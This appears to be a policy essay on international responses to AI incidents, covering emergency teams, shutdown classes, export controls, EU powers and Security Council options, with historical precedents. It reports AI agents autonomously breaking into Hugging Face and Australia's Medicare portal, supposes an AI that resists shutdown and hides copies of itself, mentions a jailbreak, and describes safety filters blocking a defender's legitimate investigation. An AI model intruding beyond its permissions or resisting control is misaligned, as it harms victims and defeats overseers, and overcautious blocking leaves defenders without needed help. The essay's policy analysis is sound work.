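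Sharing the lessons requires the least authority of any response to a failure. Within five days of Hugging Face disclosing the break-in, Thailand's national computer emergency response team published its own summary, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), without having to wait for an international body to approve a warning.

The nuclear Assistance Convention settles in advance who directs foreign helpers and whether the host country can sue them. AI has no equivalent, so if Brazil wanted the developer's engineers to work inside the hospital's network, lawyers might have to negotiate both points while the agent was still active.

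### If one data centre is not enough

These steps assume that somebody can still switch the agent off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, so prevention is the only option.

In extremely damaging cases, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, thousands of agents might compete for computing power until they overload a network. Gruetzemacher recommends handling this with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. They should be quick to reset and, if they fail, should leave the system disconnected. If an AI resists, officials should instead authorise increasingly severe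 measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Both kinds of response come in three classes:

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic shutdown within one organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | National emergency shutdowns and division of networks | Loss of computing power and network access over a wide area |
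| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A Class 0 response disrupts no more than one data centre, while a Class 2 response could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. As a rule of thumb, Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. The July break-in was closest to Class 0, since OpenAI could stop its agents without closing anyone else's data centre. But it is debatable whether the break-in was a loss of control in his sense, and Class 0 fits his definition awkwardly because it includes incidents that a developer can easily stop.

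Containment only limits what the AI can do. Responders also have to neutralise the threat before they lift the restrictions, because an AI that had hidden copies of itself could start again as soon as the networks came back. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. Recovery can't be complete until the threat is neutralised, and a long wait adds to the damage.

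He also proposes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps containment physically possible, however capable AI becomes. For example, large power stations would keep a manual shutdown that nobody could override through a network, and robots would stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from a system under human control. The second makes containment survivable, with measures such as emergency food supplies and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that hospitals can cope with it.

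Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier to achieve than a slowdown in AI development. That seems right for a single power station but is less obvious for every large power station in the world. He is unsure which organisation could manage such a project.

The paper includes international shutdowns among its measures but does not explain how countries would coordinate them. This is its largest gap, and the paper acknowledges it. It also accepts that no country could manage a major incident of this kind "without cooperation or violations of other nations' sovereignty".

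His rule for choosing a response also becomes harder to apply when one country bears the cost of preventing damage in another. Suppose closing a group of Irish data centres for a day would cost Ireland $200 million and prevent $500 million of damage in Brazil. The two countries together would gain $300 million, but the Irish government might want compensation, or proof that the agent was really in those data centres, before it agreed. A circuit breaker that works automatically across borders would avoid this argument during the emergency, but only if Ireland had already agreed to let an alarm in another country shut down its data centres. I doubt that getting this agreement would be as politically easy as Gruetzemacher expects circuit breakers to be.

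### The Morris worm and the first emergency teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently wanted it to spread quietly, but it kept reinfecting the same computers until they became too slow to use. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, though nobody counted them.

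Programmers at several American universities analyzed the worm and had fixes within about a day. Distributing the fixes was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could not receive the emails explaining what to do. In the first few hours, a friend of Morris had anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed the message until it was of little use. An emergency team therefore needs a way to reach people that does not depend on the system under attack.

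Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first computer emergency response team. Other organisations set up their own teams, but the teams coordinated poorly when another worm struck a network used by NASA in October 1989. In 1990 a group of these teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), so that they would already know whom to call and trust when the next incident came. It now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries.

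Restarting a computer removed the Morris worm, which stayed only in working memory, but an unpatched machine could be infected again. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has never had the power to make anyone install a patch. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

Politics can also interrupt this cooperation. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. After a suspension, engineers on both sides may still have each other's phone numbers, but they can no longer use the official channel.

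### Blocking Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and connected them into a botnet. Each infected computer generated a list of website names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to send instructions, so defenders had to block every name.

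*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that a small company, Support Intelligence, at first registered about 500 of the Conficker worm's domain names a day at its own expense. In February 2009 Microsoft, security researchers, domain registries and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft's announced partners included China's national registry, CNNIC, and American law enforcement also took part. The registries blocked names before the worm's author could use them.

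The author responded that month with a new version. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, the new version raised the number of names from 250 a day to 50,000, starting on 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. Each infected computer would try a random 500 of the 50,000 names, so if the group missed one name and the author registered it, about 1% of the computers would reach it that day. Those computers could then pass new instructions directly to other infected machines.

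Most of the new names fell under national domains such as .in for India. According to SecurityWeek, the registries that run these domains generally have no formal relationship with ICANN. Local law was sometimes an obstacle too, and Piscitello reports that some registries would not block anything without a court order. The group had no authority over the registries, so it relied on persuasion and on people who already knew each other.

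The Conficker Working Group still blocked most of the domain names, and its members considered this their biggest success because they believed it had kept the worm's author from taking control of the botnet. That judgement is a little generous, since the Rendon Group's study relied on interviews with 15 of the working group's members and also reports that the author updated nearly a million computers despite the blocking. According to ICANN's 2009 slides, *Conficker Summary and Review*, another version became active on infected computers on 1 April. But the author never used the botnet for the large attack that many experts had feared.

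The group did much worse at cleaning infected machines, and millions remained infected when the study came out. "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died", the group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared, but one security company estimated that about 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Owners of pirated copies often could not get it.

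Joffe's group could identify infected computers because they tried to contact servers that the group's members controlled, but the group had no right to enter those computers and delete the worm. Police have since found a legal way to do this. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used warrants from an American court to remove PlugX, a spying program the department links to China, from more than 4,000 computers. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, while French police, who had started the operation, dealt with those in France. Cleaning up a global infection this way would take a similar legal process in every affected country.

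A runaway AI might be easier to cut off than Conficker in one respect. The worm could run on ordinary office computers, but a frontier model needs expensive specialised chips, and most of these are in data centres whose owners are known. A few dozen phone calls might reach most of those owners. However, the tools an agent leaves behind can run on ordinary machines, as Conficker did, and the owners of those machines may never check for them.

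### How ready governments are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country using laws, official websites and other public records up to 31 August, rather than a questionnaire sent to governments. They used the answers to grade 22 abilities from S (the best) to D, and counted S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

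Sixteen of the 24 countries reached that level for monitoring AI risks, but only six (25%) reached it for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven reached it for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, and around 40% reached it for emergency response and recovery.

The figure of six may even overstate how many countries cover near misses, because a country could earn an A without any rule on them if it had an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report incidents and a published record of at least one incident it had handled. But the researchers answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so a country with good but secret arrangements would have scored badly. More than half of the sampled countries are rich, so the results may not apply to the rest of the world.

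The survey's authorship also matters. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event hosted by China's internet regulator. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme and several other foreign experts contributed. China is one of the countries assessed, and it campaigns for more international coordination on AI, which the survey recommends. But the survey publishes its criteria for every grade, so a sceptical government can check the grades. The gaps it found are also plausible, given how long the Medicare warning took to reach the right people in a rich country with its own AI Safety Institute.

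Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on testing rather than coordinating emergency responses. Members have run joint tests of AI agents and published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. In an emergency, they could compare results, check whether other companies' models had the same fault, and advise their governments.

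They could do this only with models they had access to. The network was set up without a treaty, as a forum for technical cooperation. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, shut down a data centre or send investigators into a country. It also has no public duty roster like that of a national emergency team. Some members, such as the EU's AI Office, have their own legal powers under domestic or EU law, but the network does not extend those powers.

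China was not a founding member, so the older emergency teams would probably be a better way to work with Beijing. China's national team, CNCERT, belongs to FIRST and helped write the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Zhang and colleagues. China also has emergency guidelines for generative AI, which cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. CNCERT and its foreign counterparts already exchange warnings about ordinary malware. Adding AI incidents to that exchange would be quicker than building a new organisation, though the teams would need AI specialists and a way to reach developers at night.

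### Help from a rival country

In July, the safety filters of a leading American AI company, which Fortune (2026) does not name, blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an attack. Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. The US government had put its developer, Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. With GLM-5.2, the staff did in hours what would usually have taken days, and the attack records and the stolen credentials in them never left Hugging Face.

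The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that comparable American tools were more restricted. At the same meeting, China's ambassador called for cross-border cooperation and emergency response, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected a global regulatory scheme.

Z.ai had already published the weights, so Hugging Face did not need to ask for them. Nobody in China decided to help, so calling this cooperation between rivals would overstate it. In an emergency, published weights may be more dependable than a promise of help, because neither government can withdraw a model that the victim has already downloaded. But an attacker can download the same, equally unrestricted model. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

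American developers could reduce the problem by approving defenders before an attack. OpenAI approved Hugging Face only after the attack. Developers could fairly easily approve the emergency teams of friendly countries in advance too. They would probably be less willing to give China's team, CNCERT, a model with its hacking restrictions removed, and CNCERT might not want to send records of an attack on a Chinese dam to an American company.

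Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run on their own machines. Most hospitals do not have the machines to do this, but a national emergency team could keep a model ready for all of them. If the best available model came from a rival country, the team could run it on computers with no outside connection.

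## What governments and the Security Council can compel

OpenAI shared its records with Hugging Face voluntarily. If a developer refuses to share records, stop a model or pay for damage, someone needs the legal power to compel it. The United States can give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American companies, and the EU can set conditions for selling to its 450 million people. A country with neither advantage must rely mostly on its own criminal law, other governments' goodwill and some old rules of international law.

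### What a developer's home state can order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations.

The department used its power over exports. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.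 Earlier controls had concentrated on chips and the tools for making them.

The government acted because a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that other public models had similar weaknesses. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, but it did not consider the order a fair way to do so.

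The department let some approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports, citing the commerce secretary's letter, that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of future models. The government therefore gained some influence over future models without a new law.

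The June order shows that a developer's home government can cut off hundreds of millions of people from a model almost immediately. It is weaker evidence that the United States could deal with a failure like the Hugging Face break-in. An export order limits who may use a model, but not what the company does with it. If the department had issued the same order for OpenAI's research model in July, American staff could still have run the test that led to the attack. Export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they would not help with open-weight models.

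Washington has other tools, though none was designed to stop an unsafe training run:

- The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with a foreign connection after declaring a national emergency.
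- The Justice Department can prosecute computer intrusion. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would watch AI "closely through the Department of Justice", according to Arab News.
- The White House can simply ask. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners that the government had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the normal procedure.

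When a government with such broad discretion gives its reasons only verbally, neither the company nor the public can easily tell whether it is responding to a danger or retaliating. Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year, after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the June order.

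China could probably stop one of its own developers more easily. Since 2023 its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Developers there are also less able to challenge an order in court.

### What a large market can demand

The EU is home to few frontier developers, but most of them want to sell there. Under the AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to follow the EU's rules, wherever it trained the model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office, which can:

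- demand documents and information from the developer;
- test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with sales of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. It could also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access, which matters because a regulator often needs the records to prove any other violation. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

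These powers are too new to judge by results. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. At that speed, an AI case that began in August 2026 could run into 2028. The Commission can demand information much sooner, and a developer might change its behaviour to avoid a formal case.

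The larger difficulty is that the rules apply mainly to models on the EU market. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model nobody can buy in Europe, at least unless the company uses it to provide a service there. Withdrawing a model from the EU market is also a poor remedy for an attack, because it wouldn't stop an agent running in Oregon from breaking into hospitals in Lisbon.

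A company could also leave the EU if complying with its rules became too expensive, or release its models there later than elsewhere. The threat to restrict a model works best when the company expects to earn more from European customers than compliance would cost.

### What a harmed state can do alone

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June. Australia was not home to OpenAI's headquarters, had a smaller market than Europe's, and was not a member of the Security Council. Prime minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York about the breach on 23 September, as the Council met there to discuss AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

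Australia's ban on computer intrusion applies even when the intruder is abroad. But prosecutors generally have to prove that somebody intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI had not instructed its agent to break in, so a court would have to decide whether a company can intend an intrusion that none of its staff directed.

Australia would also have trouble getting evidence. Since 2024 an agreement with the United States has let Australian police order some data directly from American technology companies, but police may not use the agreement to target an American company, so they would have to ask the US Justice Department for OpenAI's logs. Australia's parliament can question the company at a hearing, and its committees can summon staff who work in Australia, but they can't force an executive in San Francisco to attend or to bring the agent's records.

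A country has some bargaining power over AI developers based abroad. Australia has required social media companies to keep children under 16 off their platforms since December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, and the large American companies complied rather than leave. Australia could similarly require AI developers to provide incident reports and access to logs as a condition of selling to its government. A poorer country with fewer customers would find this harder, because a developer might stop serving it.

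### The duty not to let your territory harm others

International law gives a harmed country a claim against another government rather than against the company. The claim rests largely on two old cases.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. Canada and the United States agreed to send the dispute, known as the Trail Smelter case, to a tribunal. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation even though the smelter was privately owned. The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions and required it to install monitoring instruments.

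The Corfu Channel case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines. It reasoned that Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it had not warned the ships. The court said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

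Britain also lost part of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect them as evidence, and the court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A government whose hospitals are under attack from a foreign data centre might want to break into the developer's servers to see what the agent was doing. The Corfu Channel judgment suggests that this could be unlawful even if the government's suspicions were correct.

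These cases are difficult to apply to AI, first because states disagree about whether the duty extends to computer networks. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with information technology. France treats this as a legal obligation, while Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of this kind.

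Even if the duty applies, a government does not break it every time a company on its territory causes harm. A private company's acts normally count as the government's own only if the government directed or controlled them. Otherwise, the harmed country has to show that the government knew, or perhaps should have known, about the danger and did not take reasonable steps.

This would be hard to show for the Medicare breach. The intrusion was over before OpenAI noticed it, and there is no sign that the US government knew earlier. Australia could argue that Washington should have required better monitoring, but there is no agreed standard for what a reasonable government requires of an AI developer. Reading non-public files may also fall short of the serious injury in the Trail case, which concerned years of damage to crops and trees.

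Australia would be in a stronger position after a second breach if it had already formally told the US government that an American developer's agents were getting into its systems, because American officials could not then claim ignorance. A warning to the developer's home state is therefore worth sending even after the attack has stopped.

The duty also falls on the state whose territory is used, and the useful information may be somewhere else. If an American developer's agent attacks Brazil from rented servers in Ireland, Brazil's most obvious claim is against Ireland. Ireland can shut down the servers, but the people who know what the agent was doing are in California.

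Finally, the harmed country needs somewhere to take its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have consented in some form. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given one. Governments sometimes agree to arbitration, as Canada did over the smelter. Even then, a state that loses may not pay. Albania refused for decades to pay what the court had awarded. A harmed state may also take countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to the other country, but Australia is unlikely to do that to an ally it depends on for its defence.

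### What the Security Council can order

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can give a state orders without its consent. Once the Council decides that a situation threatens international peace, it can require every UN member to act. It can impose sanctions, order states to cut trade or communications, or authorise force. These decisions bind states rather than companies, so a government would have to use its own laws to carry them out.

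A Security Council decision needs votes in favour from nine of the 15 members. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

Suppose an American developer's agents are spreading through hospital systems in Brazil, Kenya and Thailand, and the United States refuses to make the developer hand over its logs. Even if the other fourteen members of the Security Council vote to order the United States to do so, it can veto the resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures under Chapter VII.

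Suppose thieves have copied the model and are running it in a data centre in a small country whose government will not intervene. If the United States and China both feel threatened, the Council could order that government to cut off the data centre's electricity. The Council's power is therefore greatest over countries that train few frontier models or none. It could also act quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took 17 days to order every country to freeze terrorists' money.

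### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Council can also impose a general duty on every country without accusing any of wrongdoing. The best precedent is Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004. In the preceding months, investigators had exposed a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments that wanted nuclear weapons and covered private sellers much less.

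Resolution 1540 bars every state from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must pass and enforce laws that prohibit such groups from making, acquiring or using them. It must also guard and track related materials, and control its borders and exports. A Security Council committee collects national reports and tries to match countries that need help with those that offer it.

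Nearly every UN member has sent the committee at least one report, but many still lack some of the required laws, and the committee can't punish them. Some governments objected in 2004 that 15 countries were making law for everyone else.

An AI version could require every state to make developers protect the weights of dangerous models, keep their agents' logs, report serious incidents and prove that they can shut their models down. Each country would write its own law, which might suit governments that dislike international regulators. Australia could then point to a binding obligation if the United States did not make a developer keep its logs.

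The comparison is weakest when it comes to why Resolution 1540 passed. The United States proposed it, and all five permanent members wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from smugglers and terrorists, which the resolution let them do without touching their own arsenals. An AI resolution would impose duties on companies that the United States and China regard as national assets, so each would have much more to lose by voting for it.

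A narrower resolution on stolen or misused models might be easier to pass. Some of it would repeat existing law. For example, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires them to ban non-state groups from doing so. The new part would specify what a developer must do to prevent its model from helping someone develop such weapons.

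### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council has discussed AI several times since Britain held the first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

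The Council has to find a threat to peace before it can use Chapter VII. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* argued that AI was squarely within the Council's mandate, because algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war. A break-in at a medical statistics portal would be much harder to describe as a threat to peace.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members, as did Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of the speakers' proposals, and 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, add the French and Russian positions. The main ones were:

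| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| United States (Michael Kratsios) | Countries should build their own expertise and share good practice, without a pause or a new global governance structure |
| China (Fu Cong) | Better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security |
| Britain (Ed Miliband) | Rigorous testing, more government insight into the companies, and a single set of global principles and standards |
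| France (Jean-Noël Barrot) | Countries should write common rules within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI |
| Russia | Each country should decide its own controls, and international talks should be between governments and by consensus |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country can support, ways to verify commitments, common tests, and notification of serious incidents |

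Britain and France wanted common rules, while the United States and Russia wanted to leave control to national governments. China's position was general enough to fit either. At least one permanent member would therefore probably have vetoed a binding resolution on frontier developers. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Kratsios had already said in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, because bureaucracy and central control would hold back its adoption (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

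The two chief executives made many requests of governments, mostly for standards, tests and warnings. Nothing on Xinhua's list would let the Security Council order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a training run.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Of the proposals made, this one would probably help a harmed country most. Australia could use the traces to check OpenAI's account of what happened without waiting for the company's permission. Traces could also help attackers, so they should probably go first to the victim and its emergency team.

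### The UN panel and the G20

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts, including Bengio as a co-chair, assess the evidence on AI and report each year. They may describe what is likely to work but not prescribe policies. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members.

The panel can't demand a company's logs or inspect a data centre, so it would judge a recent incident mainly from what the company chose to publish. It can still comment on incidents, and it called for stronger protections after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). A small country without its own AI safety institute could use the panel's assessment to question a developer's claims. Beijing and Washington might also accept a finding by experts from many countries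 more readily than one from each other's government.

Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, whose presidency it will hold in 2027. On 30 November prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He had just received a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which he read to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development, but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain".

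10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails Burnham wants the compact to have. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

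Few governments would object to these in principle, which is also their weakness. A developer could claim to meet the first today, and nobody could disprove it without a test. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. If they specify what a developer has to demonstrate and how, they could be more useful than the compact itself. Britain is also offering other countries the institute's help with testing, which would give some of them their first independent view of a frontier model.

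The G20 has no treaty and cannot issue binding orders. It works by consensus, so one member can hold up a statement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails through its G20 presidency but needs the support of the United States and China.

Standards without legal force can still change behaviour if ignoring them is expensive. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose work the G20 supports, sets non-binding rules against money laundering. It also publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Banks become more cautious about dealing with those countries, so governments often change their laws to get off the list. A British standard could gain similar force if insurers, cloud companies and government buyers refused to deal with developers that failed it. This would not require the US government's agreement,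 though US officials would probably dislike it.

### Is national regulation enough?

Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that countries should build their own capacity first. There is a reasonable case for this, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so two governments could cover most of the danger with domestic law. They have courts, police and engineers, which the Security Council lacks. The Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in a day, while Resolution 1540 took seven months from President George W. Bush's proposal to the vote. The EU can also regulate foreign developers without asking the UN.

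Even an international duty would depend on national law. If the Council ordered every country to make developers keep their logs, an American regulator would still have to check OpenAI's logs, and an American court would still have to punish a violation. A country that can't check logs or punish violations gains little from an international promise to do so.

A national regulator may reject a rule that would benefit the world as a whole if it counts only its own country's losses. Suppose a new American rule would cost developers $1 billion a year and prevent $600 million of damage in the United States and $900 million in other countries. The world would gain $500 million, but the United States would lose $400 million, so a government that considered only its own country would reject the rule. People in the countries that suffer most of the damage cannot vote in American elections and may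 not be able to sue.

Governments also compete with each other, much as companies do. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. If Congress considered a six-month limit on training, opponents would say that China would use the time to catch up, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about American developers. Each government might refuse to adopt a limit alone but accept one that also bound the other.

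National regulation could deal with much of what went wrong in 2026. Better American rules on testing and monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins without a treaty. But Australia cannot make the United States adopt those rules, and neither country can make a third government secure a model that one of its companies is about to publish.

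## How earlier technologies came under international limits

Governments have sometimes agreed to limit a technology that no country could control alone. They have limited nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and chemical and biological weapons. Some of these agreements took a few years and others took decades. Disasters prompted only some of them.

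### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, seven months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, an American committee proposed an international body that would own or control everything needed to make atomic weapons. This would have simplified inspection, because any government uranium plant outside the body's control would have been a violation, even if its purpose was peaceful.

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls were in place, and the Soviet Union insisted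 on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

A fairer plan might have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's archive, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons AI researchers have drawn from the Baruch Plan's failure, including that a rival will not accept rules that lock in another country's lead.

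### From Castle Bravo to the Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was 15 megatons, though planners had expected 6. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that fallout sickened islanders and contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger area. One of the fishermen died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that a halt would help the Soviet Union catch up.

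The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Meanwhile, their negotiators could not agree on how to check compliance with a permanent ban. Instruments abroad could detect most explosions in the air, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

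Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that American officials at one stage wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to cover about 20% of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, or about 3%. If inspectors chose tremors at random and inspected a fraction f of them, their chance of catching at least one of n secret tests would be roughly:

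1 − (1 − f)^n

If a country carried out five secret tests, 20 inspections would catch at least one about 67% of the time, and three inspections would do so about 14% of the time. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. By 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three as spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

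In July 1963 Khrushchev suggested leaving underground tests out of a nuclear test ban, which made inspections unnecessary. Negotiators then finished the text in ten days (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*). The treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space. It came nine years after the Castle Bravo test and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to ease tensions.

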